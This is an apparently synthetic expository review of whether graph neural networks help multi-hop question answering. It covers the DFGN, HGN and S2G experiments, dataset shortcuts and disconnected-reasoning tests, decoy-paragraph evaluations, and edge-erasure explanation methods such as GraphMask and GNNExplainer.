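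In the rebuilt system, one copy of RoBERTa-large scores each HotpotQA paragraph against the question and keeps at most three. A second copy encodes the question and those paragraphs together as word vectors. DFGN's graph block, which includes the entity graph, the masks and the question updates, then refines these vectors, and a final layer predicts the answer and the supporting sentences. In the version without a graph, the word vectors go straight to the final layer.

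Shao and colleagues trained both versions in two ways. *Fine-tuning* adjusts RoBERTa's parameters as well as the layers above it. With a *frozen* encoder, RoBERTa keeps the parameters from its general pretraining, and training adjusts only the layers above it. They also tried three replacements for the graph block, but only with the frozen encoder. The table gives joint scores for answers and supporting sentences.

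| Between the encoder and the final layer | Fine-tuned, exact match | Fine-tuned, F1 | Frozen, exact match | Frozen, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.98 | 73.78 | 32.26 | 59.76 |
| DFGN's graph block | 45.91 | 73.93 | 36.45 | 63.75 |
| Graph attention over entities | – | – | 35.79 | 61.91 |
| Self-attention over the same entities | – | – | 35.41 | 61.77 |
| Two-layer Transformer over all words | – | – | 36.23 | 63.82 |

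The graph block added about 4 points to both scores when the encoder was frozen, but made almost no difference when the encoder was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised F1 by 14 points even without a graph.

The gain in the frozen setting does not seem to come from the graph structure either. A two-layer Transformer, which receives no entities or edges, did as well as the graph block. A frozen encoder may benefit from any trainable layers that combine information across words. Shao and colleagues report one score for each version and do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

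### Graph attention as restricted self-attention

RoBERTa is a Transformer, a type of network in which every word can draw information from every other word through *self-attention*. Shao and colleagues point out that graph attention is a special case of self-attention, and Joshi (2025) gives the equations for this relationship in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*.

Suppose there are $n$ items, which may be words or entities, and a score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant item $j$ is to item $i$. Self-attention gives item $i$ the new vector

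$$h_i' = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, W_V h_j \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

where $W_V$ is a learned matrix. Graph attention does the same but adds up only the messages from $i$'s neighbours. The *adjacency matrix* $A$ records who they are: $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins $j$ to $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weights then become

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_{ik}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

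If every entry of $A$ is 1, so that every item neighbours all items including itself, the second formula becomes the first. Graph attention is therefore self-attention with some of the weights forced to zero. The two kinds of network often compute $s_{ij}$ differently, and a full Transformer layer has further steps, but these differences don't change the role of $A$.

In the river question, suppose that for the Ohio River node $\exp(s)$ is 1 for Rand Paul, 3 for Galt House and 1 for Ohio River itself. Self-attention gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The entity graph has no edge between Rand Paul and Ohio River, so graph attention gives weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Self-attention can get arbitrarily close to those weights by learning a very low score for Rand Paul. Graph attention can't match self-attention's weights, because the missing edge keeps Rand Paul's weight at 0 whatever the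 scores are.

The adjacency matrix thus encodes prior knowledge about which connections matter, which a network can then use without having to learn it. On HotpotQA, however, the matrix rules out fewer connections than one might expect. In Shao and colleagues' graphs, an average of 28.8% of the entries were 1. The figure was 18.7% or lower for the sparsest fifth of the questions and above 36.8% for the densest fifth, with a maximum of 100%.

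Shao and colleagues isolated the effect of the matrix by comparing graph attention with self-attention over the same entities, using the same scoring formula. As the table shows, the two differed by 0.14 F1 points. They also performed similarly at every density, which suggests that self-attention learned to ignore irrelevant entities without help from the graph.

RoBERTa-large's 24 layers of self-attention all run before DFGN's two rounds of message passing. Any of those layers can carry information directly between "Rand Paul" and "Ohio River".

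### Signs of entity connections in the encoder

Shao and colleagues also looked for such connections inside the pretrained model. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which compute separate sets of attention weights. The researchers searched for heads that put much more weight on the words of named entities than on other words, and they describe four patterns:

- Entities attend to other entities. "American Physicist" and "Czech" put high weight on "Emil Wolf".
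- Attributes attend to the entity they describe. "Filmmaker", "film critic" and "teacher" put high weight on "Thom Andersen".
- Words attend to an entity that their own sentence mentions only as a pronoun. "Sri Lanka", in a sentence about "he", puts high weight on "Julian Bolling" in the sentence before.
- Entities attend to the last token of their sentence, which the final layer uses to decide whether the sentence is a supporting fact.

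An entity graph like DFGN's covers only the first pattern. Shao and colleagues conclude that self-attention is more general and flexible. The examples show that the encoder can connect entities, but they are weak evidence that it answers questions this way. The search was designed to find heads that focus on entities, and a high attention weight doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

### The consequence for explanations

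Suppose the fine-tuned encoder has already combined the two Galt House sentences, so that its vector for "Ohio River" marks the river as the likely answer. The graph block still computes masks and attention weights, and a researcher can still draw a path from them, but the encoder would have done most of the computation that path describes before the graph block started.

The experiment makes this plausible but does not show that it happens. Each row of the table is a separately trained model, and "frozen" means only that the encoder's weights stay fixed during training. A model trained with a graph could therefore rely on it heavily and still score the same as a model that learned to answer without one.

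The scores also don't show that the model without a graph combines the two facts, since it might reach the answer by a shortcut.

### Results in favour of graphs

HGN also uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, and Fang and colleagues report that joint F1 on the development questions rose from 71.02 without the graph to 74.37 with the full graph. A graph of only paragraphs and sentences gave most of that gain. The full graph improved supporting-fact F1 by 2.75 points and answer F1 by 1.64, so it helped more with selecting evidence than with answering.

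HGN's graph may help where DFGN's did not because it contains information missing from the plain text. Even the simpler graph of paragraphs and sentences includes Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which can directly connect one fact to the next.

The baseline may also be part of the reason. Shao and colleagues' model without a graph scored 73.78 with the same type of encoder, 2.76 points above HGN's version without a graph. Fang and colleagues compared HGN with what they call the plain RoBERTa model and did not try replacing the graph with ordinary Transformer layers. Their result therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the graph from that of extra trainable layers.

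In *Graph Attention with Hierarchies for Multi-hop Question Answering*, He, Gorinski and colleagues (2023) tried to improve HGN further. HGN updates all its nodes at once, whereas their method, GATH, updates one level at a time, for example all sentences, then all entities, then all paragraphs. Later levels therefore receive messages from nodes that have already gathered information. The researchers tested four orders of updating the levels.

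| Order of updates | Answer F1 | Supporting facts, exact match | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once (HGN) | 78.3 | 60.4 | 70.3 |
| Paragraphs, sentences, entities | 80.1 | 54.2 | 66.5 |
| Entities, sentences, paragraphs | 80.3 | 38.3 | 61.2 |
| Sentences, paragraphs, entities | 80.7 | 38.7 | 61.5 |
| Sentences, entities, paragraphs | 80.6 | 60.5 | 71.5 |

The best order, combined with new edges between the question and the sentences, reached a joint F1 of 71.9 and raised joint exact match from 42.7 to 43.9. The improvement does not seem to come from depth alone, because an ordinary second layer of graph attention lowered joint F1 slightly, to 70.0.

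The four orders gave almost the same answer scores but very different scores for supporting sentences. Two of them selected exactly the right sentences for under 39% of the questions, compared with 60.5% for the best order. A change to the graph network can therefore make the displayed evidence much worse without making the answers worse. This fits the concern that HGN's answers and supporting sentences come from separate outputs.

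He, Gorinski and colleagues also could not reproduce HGN's original score. Using the published code, they reached a joint F1 of about 70 instead of 74, and the original researchers could not help them explain the gap. Their retrained HGN had a graph but still scored below the 71.02 that Fang and colleagues reported without one. Differences in training can therefore change the score by as much as the effect attributed to the graph. GATH's gains are more reliable when measured against the retrained HGN, but the study did not test a version without a graph.

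On WikiHop, a graph network helps some models more than others. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Multihop Reasoning*, Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2022) reimplemented Entity-GCN and Tang and colleagues' path-based model, and built a hybrid of the two. All three used ELMo word vectors. Removing the graph network lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 62.5% for Entity-GCN and from 67.0% to 62.3% for the hybrid, but only from 64.6% to 64.3% for the path-based model. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that an attention layer between the question and the nodes compensates for the missing graph network in the path-based model. However, the hybrid lost the most accuracy even though it has a similar layer.

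### A reader without an entity graph

*Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) presents "select-to-guide" (S2G), a system that beat HGN on HotpotQA's test set with a joint F1 of 75.45 against 74.21. Much of S2G's design is for choosing paragraphs. It picks the most relevant one, uses that paragraph as a new question to score the others again, and then reads the top three together to choose the final two. For the river question, the paragraph on Rand Paul's campaign could help it find the one on the Galt House.

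Most of S2G's advantage over HGN comes from its method of choosing paragraphs. When both used the large encoder ALBERT, S2G had a joint exact match of 49.6% on the development questions and HGN had 47.0%. When Wu and colleagues replaced S2G's method with SAE's, its score fell to 47.4%. The part of S2G that reads the chosen paragraphs is therefore about as good as HGN.

Wu and colleagues also added a simplified version of HGN's graph, with edges between sentences and entities, to S2G. This slightly lowered performance on both answers and supporting sentences. The result still comes from retraining, but it extends Shao and colleagues' finding to a stronger system and a different type of graph.

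S2G has no entity graph, but it still imposes a graph structure. It inserts a marker before each sentence and lets the marker exchange information only with the words of that sentence and with other markers. In the equations above, this restriction is an adjacency matrix, and the markers act as sentence nodes. The layers that predict the answer span also block attention to and from every sentence that S2G has not selected as evidence. But by then the encoder has mixed information from all the sentences in both paragraphs.

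### Which parts of the graph matter

In the master's thesis *From GNNs to Sparse Transformers* (University of Cape Town), Acton (2023) varied the graph's edges on WikiHop. The nodes stood for documents, entities and candidate answers. One experiment compared hand-built edges with a fully connected graph. Another, using a model with BERT, compared hand-built edges with random ones. Acton ran each comparison with and without giving the network each edge's type as input.

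| Graph | Accuracy with edge types (%) | Accuracy without edge types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First model, hand-built edges | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| First model, fully connected | 64.4 | 61.5 |
| BERT model, hand-built edges | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| BERT model, random edges | 63.8 | 64.5 |

Without edge types, the hand-built graph was no better than a random one and slightly worse than a fully connected one. With edge types, the hand-built graph clearly beat the random one but barely beat the fully connected one. The fully connected graph kept the types of the hand-built edges and labeled all other pairs as unconnected, so its labels gave the network the same information. As in Entity-GCN, most of the benefit came from labeling how two nodes are related rather than from preventing unrelated nodes from exchanging messages.

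Removing the edges that join mentions of the same entity raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.0%, which runs against the usual account of multi-hop reasoning. These edges correspond to the link between the two Galt House mentions, and Acton calls the improvement "highly surprising". Most of the figures come from single training runs. When Acton trained three of the models five times each, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to about half a point. The 1.8-point gain is therefore probably more than noise, but the 0.3-point advantage over the fully connected graph could be chance.

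Acton's best graph networks used the Transformer's form of attention and update, but they were still far less accurate than *sparse Transformers*. These models read the individual words of the documents and save memory by letting each word attend to only some of the others. Acton suggests that they probably do better because pretraining covers the whole model instead of only the part that supplies the word vectors, and because individual words preserve detail that is lost when a single node stands for a whole phrase or document.

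## Questions that can be answered without connecting the documents

A model without a graph may match DFGN on HotpotQA because its text encoder connects the two documents, or because many of the questions can be answered without connecting them. In 2019, three research groups found that much of the dataset consists of such questions.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal protected by a nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name and ignoring the reserve.

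Selecting the right supporting sentences would not show that a model connected the documents either. It could select the sentence about the reserve because that sentence shares the word "Lomako" with the question, and the sentence about the bonobo because it contains "formerly called". The model would then get full marks for its answer and its evidence without identifying which animal the reserve protects.

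*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses a calculation to show why such shortcuts can succeed more often than full reasoning. Suppose a model gets each step of a question right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Working through all $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p^k$, while $r$ doesn't depend on the number of steps. If $p$ is 0.9, a four-step chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy.

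### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It uses BERT to process the question with each paragraph separately, producing an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

This reader had an answer F1 of 67.08 on HotpotQA's validation questions. On the official test at the time, DFGN had 68.49 and the best system listed had 69.76. Given only five words of each question, starting from the question word, the reader still scored 52.13.

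People can do the same. Graduate students scored 87.37 F1 on 200 bridge questions when they saw all ten paragraphs. Another group, who saw the paragraph with the answer but not the other gold paragraph, scored 82.06. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by whether they needed both paragraphs:

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
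| Other paragraphs offer no plausible rival answer | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Has only one step | 8% | When did Poison release "Shut Up, Make Love"? |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Comparison questions were harder to answer without connecting the documents. The single-paragraph reader was close to chance on most of them, such as those asking which of two writers was born first.

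The 35% of questions with no rival answer might need both paragraphs if the reader had to search all of Wikipedia, which describes many animals and many actresses. In that setting, the single-paragraph reader scored 38.40, compared with 48.87 for CogQA. The single-paragraph reader struggled largely to find the evidence, because a keyword search for the reserve does not turn up the article on bonobos. Its score rose from 39.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs to 53.12 when the researchers added the two gold ones. CogQA's advantage may therefore come mainly from finding the second article, which is a real hop but is made by BERT rather than the graph network.

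### Reading single sentences, or no documents

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence, then picks the one most likely to contain the answer. The better of two versions picked a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with about 6% and 5% for random choice. These figures somewhat overstate how many questions such a model could answer, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

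A second model, given the query and the candidate answers but no documents, chose the right candidate for 59.7% of WikiHop's validation questions. Chen and Durrett list Entity-GCN at 64.8% and Song and colleagues' graph network at 62.8%. One query asks for a person's employer, and only one candidate, a university, is an organisation that could employ anyone.

This result helps explain why the graph network in De Cao and colleagues' experiments was much more useful when placeholders hid the candidates' names. Without the names, a model can no longer rule out candidates by type, so it may depend more on the graph.

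Multiple-choice answers seem to be part of the reason models can answer without connecting the documents. Chen and Durrett made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine random entities from the documents to each correct answer. A model that did not read the documents scored 68.0% on it, and two models that did read them scored only 68.8% and 70.0%. When they trained the better of those two to find the answer in the text, and used the choices only at test time, it scored 76.0%.

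### Adding decoy paragraphs

These experiments show that a model *can* do well without connecting the documents. To test whether a trained model relies on shortcuts, *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) added paragraphs designed to mislead a model that does.

One question asks where a company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The answer is Mumbai, where Tata Consultancy Services is based. Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph about the company, changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaced the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit". A model that only looks for a headquarters now finds two and can't reliably choose between them without identifying Warrier's employer. In a manual check of 50 such examples, none of the altered copies contradicted the correct answer.

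The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for a recurrent reader and for a version that processes the question in two steps and learns to find the bridge entity. Neither uses a graph network. The test included four decoys for each supporting paragraph that contains the answer.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With decoys | With decoys, after training on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent reader | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
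| Recurrent reader, also trained on supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step reader | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step reader, also trained on supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

In 96.3% of the cases where decoys made the first model fail, its new answer included text from a decoy. Training on supporting facts made the recurrent reader more resistant to decoys, but it helped the two-step reader only when the training data also contained decoys.

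The models may have recovered in the last column without learning to connect paragraphs. Min and colleagues also tried harder distractors, choosing the paragraphs most likely to mislead their single-paragraph reader. Its F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, then rose to 60.10 after retraining on similar paragraphs. That reader cannot connect paragraphs, so its recovery must have come from other clues. One such clue is that a decoy's random title would appear nowhere else in the text, so Jiang and Bansal added another document that mentions it.

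### Disconnected reasoning

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test that works on any model without changing the wording of the documents. They define *disconnected reasoning* as reaching a result by combining outputs from separate parts of the evidence, none of which contains all the supporting facts.

Let $C$ be the set of paragraphs for a question and $F$ the supporting ones. The test divides $F$ into two non-empty groups, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and runs the model twice, once on $C \setminus F_2$ and once on $C \setminus F_1$. Suppose these runs give the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, with confidence scores $s(a_1)$ and $s(a_2)$, and select the supporting facts $G_1$ and $G_2$. The combined results are

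$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a) \qquad \hat{F} = G_1 \cup G_2$$

The test takes the more confident answer, $\hat{a}$, and pools the supporting facts into $\hat{F}$. If $\hat{a}$ is the correct answer, or $\hat{F}$ equals $F$, the model can get that result without connecting the two groups. With more than two supporting facts, the test tries every way of dividing them and counts the question if any division gives a correct result.

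For the bonobo question, one run is given the bonobo paragraph but not the reserve paragraph, and it could confidently answer "pygmy chimpanzee". The other run is given only the reserve paragraph and would probably answer with less confidence. The combined answer is then correct, and the combined evidence is also correct if each run selects the supporting paragraph in its input.

Trivedi and colleagues calculate how much of a model's score disconnected reasoning could explain by taking the lower of the ordinary score and the combined score for each question. They tested XLNet, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, and a recurrent baseline. XLNet's answer F1 on HotpotQA was 71.9, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points. Across all their measures of answers and supporting facts, the unexplained part was between 10.5 and 21.6 points. XLNet scored 83.9 for supporting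 sentences, so at least 62 of those points can be earned without connecting paragraphs.

The part of the score that disconnected reasoning could not account for was about the same for the recurrent baseline as for XLNet. XLNet scored 14 points higher on the joint measure of answers and supporting paragraphs, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 3 of those points.

The test shows how much of a score provides no evidence of a hop, so the 17.5 points do not directly measure how much XLNet connects paragraphs. The graduate students in Min and colleagues' study can certainly connect two paragraphs, but they scored 82 with one gold paragraph missing, so the test would attribute most of their score to disconnected reasoning too. A model might likewise make the hop when it has all the evidence and guess well when it does not. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem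 that a model may already know the missing fact.

They also tested how much of the dataset can be solved without connecting the documents by training XLNet on the divided evidence, so that it never saw both supporting paragraphs together. It still reached 59.8 F1 for answers, 75.7 for supporting sentences and 91.2 for supporting paragraphs. A high supporting-fact score from SAE or HGN is therefore weak evidence that the graph passed information between the documents.

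As a remedy, Trivedi and colleagues show a model each question twice, once with all its supporting paragraphs and once with some missing. The model earns points only if it also recognises when the evidence is insufficient. This lowers the answer score a model can get through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, instead changed the training method to separate the effects of disconnected reasoning and true multi-hop reasoning. They report a gain of 5.8 points in the part of the supporting-sentence score that comes from true multi-hop reasoning.

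### Datasets designed to require every step

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia articles and Wikidata facts. Each question comes with the chain of facts behind its answer. For example, a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, comes with the chain (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). For questions with a bridge entity, the first article must mention that entity but not the answer.

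Producing the chains is harder than selecting supporting sentences. A recurrent baseline had an F1 of 65.3 for supporting sentences but 14.9 for the facts in the chain. People averaged 75.6 on the chains in a sample of 100 questions. A correct chain would show that a model can state the relations in order, but the model's answer may not depend on the chain, just as it may not depend on the supporting sentences.

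A single-paragraph BERT reader scored 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA, which Ho and colleagues take as evidence that many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need several hops. However, before they split the dataset, a single-hop model averaged 86.7 F1 on all of it. They put every question this model solved into the training set, and divided the rest among the development set, the test set and a small "hard" part of the training set. The solved questions make up 80% of the dataset, so a model trained on it learns mostly from questions that don't need a second hop.

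For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues started from single-hop questions and joined them into chains of two to four steps. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become a question about who succeeded Namibia's first president. They kept a pair only if trained models failed two tests:

- A model that saw the second question with "Sam Nujoma" removed should not find the answer in the paragraphs.
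- A model that saw the first question without any paragraphs should not know the answer.

Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions passed. The researchers also made sure that the training and test questions shared no steps or answers, and took the distracting paragraphs from the evidence for other questions. They compared the three datasets by training each model on about 20,000 questions from each dataset.

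| F1 score | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph, answers | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that never sees the question, answers | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that never sees the question, supporting paragraphs | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning, answers | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

A model can identify nearly all the supporting paragraphs in 2WikiMultiHopQA without seeing the question, so supporting-fact scores on that dataset are especially uninformative. MuSiQue removes the clue that makes this possible, and the one-paragraph model scores roughly half as high there.

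Shortcuts probably still matter in MuSiQue. The model that scored 37.8 through disconnected reasoning scored only 47.3 with all the evidence, so disconnected reasoning reached 80% of the full score. The ratio is also 80% for 2WikiMultiHopQA (63.4 and 79.5). The comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different questions and longer chains offer more ways to divide the evidence.

The change in accuracy with the number of hops is another sign that some questions can be answered without connecting the documents. A system that breaks the question up and answers one step at a time scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on two-, three- and four-hop questions, as expected if errors accumulate. A model that reads everything at once scored around 42 on all three, which is consistent with answering the last step directly.

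A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one step. The model must identify which copy is answerable. The one-paragraph model's score falls from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best model's from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Shortcuts in large language models

Large language models behave similarly. *NeoQA* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about generated news events, with "unanswerable" as one option. When the researchers removed only the evidence about the bridge entity, most of the models' errors were shortcut answers, which would have been correct with that evidence present. Nearly all the models were more likely to overlook missing evidence on questions they answered correctly when the evidence was complete.

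Language models can also use memorised facts as shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that associate the start of a reasoning chain directly with its end. It reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when these shortcuts are removed.

### Tests on DFGN, SAE and CogQA

Most of the experiments so far used no graph network. They show what the datasets allow, but not how a graph-based reader reached its answers. DFGN might connect the two paragraphs even for questions that do not require it.

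*Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) tested two graph-based readers, DFGN and SAE, with an attack meant to lead models to follow broken reasoning chains. Both were well ahead of HotpotQA's original baseline on ordinary questions but lost more exact-match accuracy than the baseline did under the attack. DFGN's accuracy fell below 30%, 4.3 points below the baseline's. *Ask to Understand* (2022) also reports a significant decline for DFGN on Jiang and Bansal's decoys.

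A network that followed only the correct edges should have resisted the attack better than the baseline, so these results are evidence against the idea that a graph protects a model from shortcuts. They do not show that DFGN ignored its graph, because misleading text can add entities and edges to the graph, and a network that relied heavily on these additions could also fail.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA's bridge questions into their two steps to test whether multi-hop systems can also answer each step separately. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film (*End of Days*), and the second asks for the year of the promo for *End of Days* (1999). Here, a model answers the full question and the second sub-question correctly but answers the first incorrectly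 with *True Lies*.

Three trained systems, DFGN, CogQA and DecompRC, were tested on 1,000 manually checked questions and their sub-questions. DecompRC splits questions into parts and uses no graph network. The table covers only full questions that a system answered correctly. "Lenient" scoring accepts answers that largely overlap with the correct one.

| Share of correctly answered questions | DFGN | CogQA | DecompRC |
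|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sub-question wrong, exact scoring | 60.4% | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| At least one sub-question wrong, lenient scoring | 48.9% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| Only the first wrong, lenient scoring | 23.1% | 24.7% | 22.3% |
| Only the second wrong, lenient scoring | 16.7% | 9.1% | 11.0% |

In the third row, the system gets the final step right but cannot name the bridge entity, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce. The two graph-based systems show this pattern about as often as DecompRC. Tang, Ng and Tung observe that in many failures the text around the answer closely resembles the second sub-question, so a system could find the answer by matching words.

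The fourth row needs another explanation. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and names the bridge entity, so it should be easier. Failures on it suggest that systems trained on long two-part questions struggle with short ones. Some of the first-step failures may have the same cause, so the failure rates probably overstate how often these systems took shortcuts. *Omanic* (2026) extends this kind of test to large language models, using 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and their answers.

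Xiao and colleagues conclude that DFGN produces "reliable and explainable reasoning chains". Yet under lenient scoring, DFGN could not answer the first sub-question for 32% of the questions it got right. If it displays a path through *End of Days* for such a question, the path looks convincing, but DFGN may not have used it to find "1999". The sub-question test cannot show whether it did, because the test compares answers to different questions and never changes the entities or edges on the displayed path.

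## Removing edges to find what the graph network used

A more direct test of a displayed path, called *erasure*, is to remove edges from the trained network's computation, without retraining it, and see whether the answer changes. If DFGN still answers "1999" after losing every message that passes through *End of Days*, it did not need the path through that film. Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed GraphMask, an erasure method for graph networks, and used it to find which edges Entity-GCN relies on to answer WikiHop questions.

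### Searching for superfluous edges

The simplest version, *erasure search*, looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction. Its advantage over reading attention weights is that a removed edge contributes nothing when the network is run again, while an edge with a low attention weight still passes a message.

Trying every set of edges is impossible for graphs of realistic size. A graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subsets of edges, a number with more than 300 digits when $n$ is 1,000. Entity-GCN's graphs have thousands of edges per question, and the search would have to treat each edge separately in each layer, because a message can matter in one layer but not in another.

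Removing one edge at a time takes much less computation, but it misses edges that can substitute for one another. In the earlier graph with five black edges and three blue ones, removing any single edge still leaves more black edges than blue, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that no edge matters.

### How GraphMask works

GraphMask trains a small network to predict which messages the original network can do without. It first runs the original network as usual and records every node vector and message. The small network, $g_\pi$, then computes a gate for each edge at each layer:

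$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\left(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\right)$$

The inputs are the vectors of the two nodes and the message between them. For Entity-GCN, Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a cheaper version that needs only the two node vectors and the edge type. A gate of 1 keeps the message and a gate of 0 replaces it with a baseline vector $b^{(k)}$, which GraphMask learns for each layer:

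$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \left(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\right) b^{(k)}$$

GraphMask then runs the original network again with the new messages. Each layer takes the altered vectors from the layer below as input, so the effects of a closed gate carry through to the output. If the prediction stays the same, the replaced messages were unnecessary.

Replacing a message with a baseline, rather than deleting its edge, keeps the number of neighbours the same. This matters because an edge can affect a network's output merely by existing. Suppose a node averages three messages, 9, 3 and 0, and gets 4. The 0 adds nothing to the sum, but deleting its edge raises the average to 6, because the network then divides by two instead of three.

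Training adjusts the gate network's parameters $\pi$ and the baselines $b$, while the original network's parameters stay fixed. The aim is to keep as few messages as possible without changing the output by more than a set tolerance:

$$\max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \min_{\pi,\, b}\; \sum_{\mathcal{G}} \left( \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\left[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\right] + \lambda \left( D\left[f(\mathcal{G}) \,\|\, f(\mathcal{G}_S)\right] - \beta \right) \right)$$

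The outer sum runs over the training examples, and the double sum counts the gates that are not fully closed. $D$ measures the difference between the outputs on the masked graph $\mathcal{G}_S$ and the full graph $\mathcal{G}$, and $\beta$ is the tolerance, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues set to 0.03. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the difference exceeds the tolerance, which increases the penalty for changing the output, and shrinks once the difference is within the tolerance.

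A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 provides no useful gradient for training. GraphMask therefore samples each gate during training from a distribution over the range from 0 to 1, with a nonzero probability of drawing exactly 0 or exactly 1. Any gate above 0 counts as open, since even a small value lets some of the message through. In the experiments, the gates settled close to fully open or fully closed.

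### Hindsight bias in a counting task

A better-known method, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced, searches for a new mask for every prediction. GNNExplainer gives each edge a value between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$-\log P\left(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\right) + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

Here $y$ is the network's prediction, $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $\sigma(M)$ is the mask. The first term rewards masks that make the prediction probable, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises large explanations. A further term pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, and the method then discards edges with low values.

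Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the two methods on a task where they knew which edges the network had to use. Each graph was a star, with 6 to 12 outer nodes joined to a centre by coloured edges. Given two colours, a one-layer network had to predict whether edges of the first colour outnumbered edges of the second, and it learned to do so without error. This requires using every edge of both colours and ignoring the rest.

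Suppose a graph has five black edges, three blue and two red, and the question is whether black edges outnumber blue ones. A correct explanation contains all eight black and blue edges. An explanation with a single black edge also produces the answer "yes", because it contains no blue edges. Its one edge is correct, so its precision is 1, but it contains only one of the eight edges, so its recall is 0.125 and its F1 is 0.22. If blue edges had outnumbered black ones, an empty explanation would have produced the correct answer, "no", because zero black edges do not outnumber zero blue ones.

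A search that penalises every kept edge selects the single edge, with a penalty of 1, over the correct explanation, with a penalty of 8. Every method that optimised a separate mask for each graph had this hindsight bias.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, gates chosen separately for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
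| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The *information bottleneck* replaces messages with random noise to see which ones the network needs. *Integrated gradients* fades the edges in and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. Integrated gradients had a fairly high F1, but its scores varied so much with the number of edges that no single cut-off always separated useful edges from superfluous ones.

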